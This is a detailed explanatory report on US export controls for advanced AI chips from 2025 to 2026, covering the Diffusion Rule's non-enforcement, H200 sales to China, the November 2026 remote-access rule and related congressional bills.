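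The decision had little practical effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule. Congress can overturn a rule by joint resolution, but the law firm Pillsbury noted that this needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump was unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy. Still, the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. An exporter who shipped chips to Poland without a licence was relying on BIS's promise not to act, which BIS could have withdrawn with another press release.

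BIS could not ignore the whole Diffusion Rule either, because in January 2025 it had merged the older licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide one. By 2026 the Diffusion Rule was the only US regulation on the books that broadly restricted AI chip exports, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. If BIS had enforced none of it, exporters would have faced no general licence requirement for those chips, even for sales to China. BIS therefore had to enforce the worldwide requirement for some buyers and not for others.

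BIS described the full division only in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It was essentially enforcing the requirement only where its 2023 controls had applied, which was in 45 countries, by Hawkins' count, and for companies with a parent in an embargoed country or Macau.

The same July rule made an exception for the United Arab Emirates. BIS moved the country into a group of close partners. That would normally have ended enforcement of the licence requirement for every buyer there, but BIS exempted only Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies. Freifeld reported that G42, Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI were among the companies that no longer needed licences for AI chips. The two Emirati companies on the list must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. For other buyers in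 the UAE, BIS was now enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, 14 months after announcing it would not enforce the rule.

### Case-by-case review for China

The January 2026 rule carried out a decision Trump announced on 8 December 2025. Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the BIS press release.

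To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, and it often limits how fast an AI model runs. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just high enough to admit it. Applications to send the more powerful GB300 to China still faced a presumption of denial.

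The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions, which the exporter has to certify in its application:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for the United States.
- The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
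- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there before export.
- The chips must not be for military use, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the administration raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. The route through the United States therefore probably gave the administration a way to collect the 25 per cent. Shipments to China from any other country still faced a presumption of denial.

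Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, and BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year. In early March, officials were discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Coons found the testimony unclear and asked in May how many H200s BIS had licensed and how many had shipped.

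The new policy applied only to buyers located in China or Macau. For Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, BIS kept the presumption of denial. BIS would therefore have reviewed an Alibaba order of H200s for Hangzhou on its merits, but applied the presumption of denial to the same order for Kuala Lumpur.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Some exporters doubted whether the order for Kuala Lumpur needed a licence, because of where BIS had put the requirement in the EAR. The 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies was originally a control on the buyer, in section 744.23, and covered all advanced AI chips. The Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips to section 742.6, as part of the worldwide licence requirement. The new provision did not need to mention Chinese parent companies, because it required a licence for everyone.

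Then BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and made no exception for requirements carried over from earlier rules. Read literally, the announcement removed the licence requirement for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia as well as for a Malaysian company. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the 2023 control on less powerful AI chips had stayed in section 744.23, so the subsidiary would have needed a licence for those chips but not for Nvidia's most powerful ones.

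"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026, made this argument and spread quickly through the government. BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said it still enforced the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. It reasoned that the policy of non-enforcement had never covered this requirement because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

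On 17 June BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered products containing the chips. This mattered because most buyers get Nvidia's chips inside servers, which other companies assemble. The uncertainty concerned these server makers rather than Nvidia. A company official told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that Nvidia could not have used the gap because the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on it by letter.

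BIS maintained that there had never been a gap. A BIS official told Hawkins that any company that had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence, even before the guidance, had broken the law. The guidance also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. But some Trump administration officials and export control specialists privately held that the requirement had taken effect only that Sunday. If they were right, a year of these unlicensed sales would have been legal.

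Some evidence supports BIS's account. In the January 2026 rule, BIS said that it "maintains" the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would have been pointless if they needed no licence. Some exporters had also kept applying for licences, including for shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. However, a presumption of denial determines how BIS treats an application, not who has to submit one, and cautious companies may apply for licences they do not need.

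The anonymous paper also claimed that BIS had told a company in writing in spring 2026 that it needed no licence for such sales to most countries. The paper gave no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. Such a letter would seriously undermine BIS's position. In July, Warren requested all such correspondence.

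BIS is probably right about what its officials intended in May 2025, since they announced stricter measures against China on the same day. But the opposing view was at least as good a reading of what BIS had published, and BIS could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence to its press release.

Nobody has established how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. A chip industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Nvidia dismissed the gap as a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as if the gap did not exist.

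The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to go on using and servicing their chips until further notice, which suggests that BIS expected to find some unlicensed chips. Without this relief, an operator with illegally exported chips could have violated the EAR just by using them. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took the relief as a sign of illicit sales. "Admits" is too strong, because BIS denied failing to enforce the controls and may have added the relief as a precaution. BIS did not define "bona fide", so operators could not be sure that the relief covered them.

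### The rule for chip foundries

Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The largest, Taiwan's TSMC, had made millions of processors for a customer that passed them on to Huawei. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries to presume that any advanced chip they made was subject to the strictest controls unless they had carried out certain checks.

The foundry rule put the chip in a controlled category, but the requirement to apply for a licence came from the Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. While BIS left that requirement unenforced for Singapore, a foundry could arguably have classified a chip correctly and still shipped it to an unknown Singaporean company without applying for a licence. Warren made this argument in a letter to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. Saif Khan, who had worked on both rules, had made much the same point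 to Hawkins.

BIS denied this gap too. According to Warren's letter, Kessler testified that a manufacturer supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. That does not fully answer the objection, because a foundry may not know its customer is a front company, and the checks were meant to help it find out. Warren also noticed that BIS first posted its June answers under a file name beginning with "fdd", the initials of the foundry due diligence rule, and later renamed the file. BIS may have planned to address foundries in that document, but its only published answer was about servers.

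### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department was encouraging exporters to sell more while they waited for clearer rules. On 16 March, the Department of Commerce (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages of AI hardware, data storage, models, security measures and applications for the American AI Exports Program. They had 90 days from 1 April to submit their proposals.

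The programme had two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium had to cover every layer of the technology and keep a standing offer that the US government could present to its allies. An "on-demand" consortium could form for a particular opportunity, such as one country's plan for a data centre, and supply only what that deal required. The Commerce Secretary would select proposals after consulting three other departments and the White House science office. Selected consortia could receive US officials' help in dealing with foreign governments, better access to federal credit, and priority when BIS reviewed their licence applications.

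Priority moves an application up the queue but does not change the standard for granting a licence. The International Trade Administration, the part of the department that promotes American exports, announced the programme, while BIS remained responsible for licences. Priority helped only with sales that needed a licence. It might have saved weeks for a group selling to Saudi Arabia, but a group selling to Germany did not need a licence. Under the withdrawn draft the German sale would have needed one too, so priority would have been much more useful.

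### Two shipments in April 2026

Suppose that in April 2026 an American server maker has two orders for 5,000 GB300s each. One comes from a Polish-owned cloud company in Warsaw and the other from a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

The text of the EAR required a licence for the order from Warsaw. The chips amount to 300 million TPP, or 38 per cent of Poland's quota, so BIS would have presumed approval if enough of the quota was still unused. But BIS was not enforcing the requirement for Poland, so the server maker could ship without a licence. The server maker still had to check that the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and that neither the buyer nor its intended use was subject to a separate restriction, such as those on military users.

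The server maker needed a licence for the order from Johor, according to BIS, and would probably not have got one. The January rule did not help, because a GB300 is too powerful for case-by-case review and the buyer was outside China. On the opposing reading, the server maker could have shipped the chips without a licence. BIS had not yet answered the question directly, so a cautious company would have applied and probably lost the sale. A company that shipped the chips in April without a licence would have learned on 31 May that BIS considered the sale illegal.

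The parent in Shenzhen could also have rented the same computing power from a Malaysian-owned data centre. Lawyers had warned in *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, May 2025) that, without the Diffusion Rule, no US export control appeared to restrict such rentals.

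## Later drafting and the rule of November 2026

In March 2026, 3DTested's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* cited Reuters as saying that the government was still preparing new rules after the withdrawal, and added that the next draft could be stricter or more liberal. The rule that BIS issued in November was stricter for Chinese companies, which could no longer freely rent large numbers of American chips abroad, and more liberal for buyers in allied countries, most of whom did not need a licence.

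### Eight months of drafting

In July BIS said in the government's regulatory agenda that it planned to issue an export control plan for AI technology that year, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026). The 2025 agenda had given a target date that had already passed. If the new entry referred to the November rule, BIS kept to its schedule this time, but the entry was vague enough that it could also have described a worldwide licence.

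By late August the plan had narrowed. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, relaying a report by The Information, described a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule that would stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in nearby countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Lawyers had pointed out this gap in May 2025. The Commerce Department was considering showing the rule to trade groups in September, but it was unclear whether it had the legal authority to issue the rule.

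The plan had grown again by the time of the final rule, which applied to data centres anywhere outside the United States, added licence requirements for five countries and tightened the checks on chip foundries. Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had generally expected some of the changes but not others. That would make sense if trade groups had seen or heard of a smaller version, but it is not clear that the September consultation took place.

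BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. The public can comment on this interim final rule until 19 January 2027. The rule is 132 pages long, three more than the March draft.

### What happened to the Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had announced that it would. BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier one, which covers only the country groups on which its 2023 list was based. The regulations no longer require a licence for Poland, for example, so an exporter with a Polish customer no longer has to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce them.

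BIS also deleted several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions and its control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes no replacement for that control.

Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived. One extends BIS's jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to every destination. Without it, BIS might have had no authority over a shipment from Taiwan to a data centre in Frankfurt, and the new control on data centres would have been easy to avoid. The other is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for chips that companies send abroad for production work. It has become more useful because chips going to Malaysia, where many chip companies have packaging plants, now need a licence.

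The partial rescission matches the September 2025 agenda entry, in which BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. The streamlined worldwide framework that BIS promised in the same entry did not appear.

### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS had planned controls on Malaysia and Thailand in 2025 but never published them.

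The requirement does not apply if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. In exchange, BIS wants monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster specifies that the company that ships or transfers the chips must file them.

This exclusion favours American cloud companies over competitors from allied countries. If Microsoft and a Japanese company each want 5,000 GB300s for a data centre in Singapore, only the Japanese company's supplier needs a licence. The 2025 plan would also have exempted companies from a few dozen friendly countries, but only for the first few months.

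The November rule also tries to discourage other governments from letting smugglers in. According to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. It is hard to know how seriously a government would take these threats. Import restrictions would hurt a large exporter like Thailand, but to impose them, Washington would have to be willing to start a trade dispute over chips.

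The new list also matters for foundries. When they and packaging companies handle chips for designers BIS has not approved, BIS now gives them fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is subject to the strictest controls. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

Because Singapore is on the list, a foundry now needs a licence to ship to an unknown Singaporean company, the kind of shipment Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about in July. The same problem could still arise with a front company in a country not on the list.

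### Data centres with Chinese customers

The most important part of the rule concerns remote access. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that an exporter could not have shipped to China.

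The November rule largely leaves that position in place and controls the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

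The licence requirement depends on a data centre's customers, not its location, although Johnson's report described the restricted data centres as being in embargoed countries. It covers a data centre in Frankfurt as well as one in Johor. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a data centre in Virginia, which can receive American chips without any of these.

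#### How much computing power the threshold allows

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, or exactly 200 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each. The rule's drafters may have started from the round number of 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and three full racks would exceed the threshold.

Training the most advanced models takes far more than 758 H100s. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations, which 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform at their 16-bit peak. A Chinese company could still use them to run existing models or train much smaller ones.

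Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the licence requirement applies because the total is 15.8 million.

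The company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all. It would struggle to train one large model across the ten sites, but it could serve a model to millions of customers, because serving needs much less communication between chips.

#### What happens when an operator crosses it

The threshold affects far more chips than the Chinese customer uses. Suppose a German cloud company orders 60,000 GB300s for one data centre and plans to rent 250 of them to a Chinese car maker. Those 250 chips total 15 million TPP. Since the requirement covers chips for use in a data centre that provides this much computing power to Chinese companies, the exporter would apparently need a licence for the whole order. The German company would have good reason to turn the car maker away or serve it from a separate site. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites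 to consider the second option.

If the German company signed the contract with the car maker a year after the chips were delivered, the change in use would itself need a licence. The same would be true if another company had taken over the chips in the meantime.

Exporters also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption does not apply here. A server assembled in Taiwan remains subject to the rule because of the American chips inside it.

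BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social media site. This lets Chinese internet companies continue serving foreign users from foreign data centres. It also makes enforcement harder, because chips used to recommend videos during the day could train a language model at night. An operator or inspector would have to know what the customer was running to distinguish the two uses.

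Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS allowed a separate 30-day period, subject to conditions, for chips already on their way when the rule took effect.

### Treasury, the National Security Council and the Nvidia affair

In a press release announcing the rule, dated 15 November, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had written and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

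Shortly before the announcement, two people familiar with the process had said that the Commerce Department was finalising the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. This gives a different impression, but both accounts could be true. BIS may have written the version reported in August, which Treasury and the National Security Council then rewrote, or the Commerce Department may only have prepared their text for publication.

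The statement reads as if BIS wanted to distance itself from the rule. This fits Caputo and Curi's partly disputed account that Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted tougher action on chip diversion. BIS may also have wanted companies to take their complaints elsewhere. But it still bears some responsibility, since Lutnick made the determination about the five countries and BIS has to process the licences.

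The announcement came during a scandal at Nvidia. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. Stan reported that US officials suspected Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the company was also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson cited reports that Alice Huang had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

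Megaspeed broke the earlier controls if it shipped restricted chips to China without a licence, but BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 suggest that renting them out from a data centre in Southeast Asia was legal. The November rule addresses both suspicions about the company by restricting such rentals and putting Singapore under a licence requirement.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November while its own investigation continued. The board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

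*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. Because this describes only what Nvidia believed, it leaves open where the chips went and whether Nvidia should have been more suspicious.

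Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. In August, however, The Information had reported the plan to restrict remote access, so the scandal probably did not prompt the rule, though it may well explain why the rule came out in mid-November. The timing also benefited the Commerce Department, which was under attack for its record on chip exports.

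House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours behind closed doors on 1 December. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later, Warren said that one of the main questions about Huang's pursuit of profit at the expense of national security was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

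### How the rule differs from the withdrawn draft

The March draft and the November rule both deal with the risk that chips sold abroad will end up serving Chinese companies. The draft would have done so by examining nearly every buyer, whereas the November rule singles out certain destinations and customers.

| | Draft withdrawn in March 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | Almost every country | The country groups behind the 2023 list and five more countries; data centres abroad if they serve enough Chinese or other embargoed customers |
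| Trigger | Virtually any AI chip export, with stricter conditions for larger numbers | The destination, or knowledge that a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
| Investment condition | At 200,000 chips: US investment and security commitments (Bloomberg), or one of the two (Reuters) | None |
| Treatment of allies | Licences for close allies too, with government assurances for larger orders (Reuters) | No general licence requirement; allied companies need licences in the five countries, while US companies are excluded |
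| Treatment of Chinese users | Existing bans stay; buyers might have to disclose their business model | Licence required for chips in data centres that rent them more than the threshold; recommendation systems exempt |

The November rule is better than the draft for a German university that wants 800 GB300s for its own research. The university needs no licence, no monitoring and no software to stop it from connecting its chips to others. A German developer with 250,000 chips gains even more, because its government does not have to arrange an investment in the United States.

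A Malaysian cloud company without Chinese customers may be slightly better or worse off under the November rule than under the draft, depending on the size of its order and how quickly BIS processes licences. It needs a licence under either system. The draft's simple review for fewer than 1,000 chips might have been quicker, but the November rule doesn't impose the draft's government assurances and investment condition on large orders. BIS had a poor record on processing licences in 2025.

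The difference is greatest for cloud companies with many Chinese customers. The draft could have required them to describe their business, and BIS might have refused a licence because of what it learned, but the press reported no specific limit in the draft on renting to Chinese companies. The November rule sets a low limit on such rentals.

The administration also gave up bargaining power. Under the draft, it could have asked Germany or Japan for investment before approving a large order. It can't do that under the November rule because most orders from those countries need no approval. This removes Saif Khan's objection that the administration would use licences as leverage over allies, though it can still use them this way with the five listed countries.

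BIS also loses the record of large orders that a worldwide licence would have given it. Under the November rule, it relies on exporters and data centres to identify their customers. Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. An honest operator can carry out these checks, but a Chinese company hiding behind a Singaporean shell company is actively trying to defeat them.

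### Legal and practical objections

The doubts raised in August about the Commerce Department's authority remained. BIS has powers over exports, and its own opinions held that renting out computing power was not an export. According to the Al Jazeera report *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), BIS replied that the change was a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for shipping chips to firms based in China. The press release likewise argues that protections for remote access should match those for physical shipments.

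The argument is strong for new chips. BIS already refuses licences because of how a buyer will use a product, for example in weapons, and renting it to a Chinese company is another use. The argument is weaker for a data centre that received its chips years ago, because no chip crosses a border when the operator continues an existing contract. This may be why the rule threatens such operators with future export restrictions. An operator that refuses to apply could lose its supply of new chips, which BIS can certainly control even if a court doubted its power over the old ones.

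Morrison Foerster also objected that the rule made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 could fairly complain if BIS now treated its conduct as a violation. But those opinions concerned the rental service, so they would not protect an operator that had obtained its chips illegally.

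Another complaint is that BIS issued the rule without consultation. Johnson noted that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. BIS had no legal duty to consult first, and there was a good practical reason not to, because a proposal with a comment period would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and data centres months to stock up on chips. But the government had been considering a rule on remote access since at least August, and could have consulted trade groups in confidence.

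The threshold will probably attract many of the comments. Morrison Foerster singled it out, along with the method of adding up linked data centres. A large cloud company may have thousands of customers whose ownership changes, and the computing power they use can rise and fall by the hour. If one customer's new parent company is in Shenzhen, the cloud company could cross the threshold without doing anything. The knowledge requirement gives it some protection until it learns of the takeover.

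### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. Three bills on chip exports are part of the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

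Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of the GB300's generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to such sales, but it can change its policy at any time, as it did for the H200 in January. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it on 30 April with support from both parties.

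It would also cover Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. If that part became law, it could give BIS a firmer legal basis for the November rule, depending on the final wording.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to introduce rules for tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitoring inventories of them. This requirement resembles the March draft, which would have let small buyers avoid a licence if the exporter monitored their chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

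The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing such equipment in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing. He had not signalled his support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal called Scott the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the bills to the defence package.

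The package is a good vehicle because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but parts of it can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. Banks reminded Huang of this at the hearing and remarked that Huang now claimed to support his legislation.

The bills had not become law by 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass them without delay.
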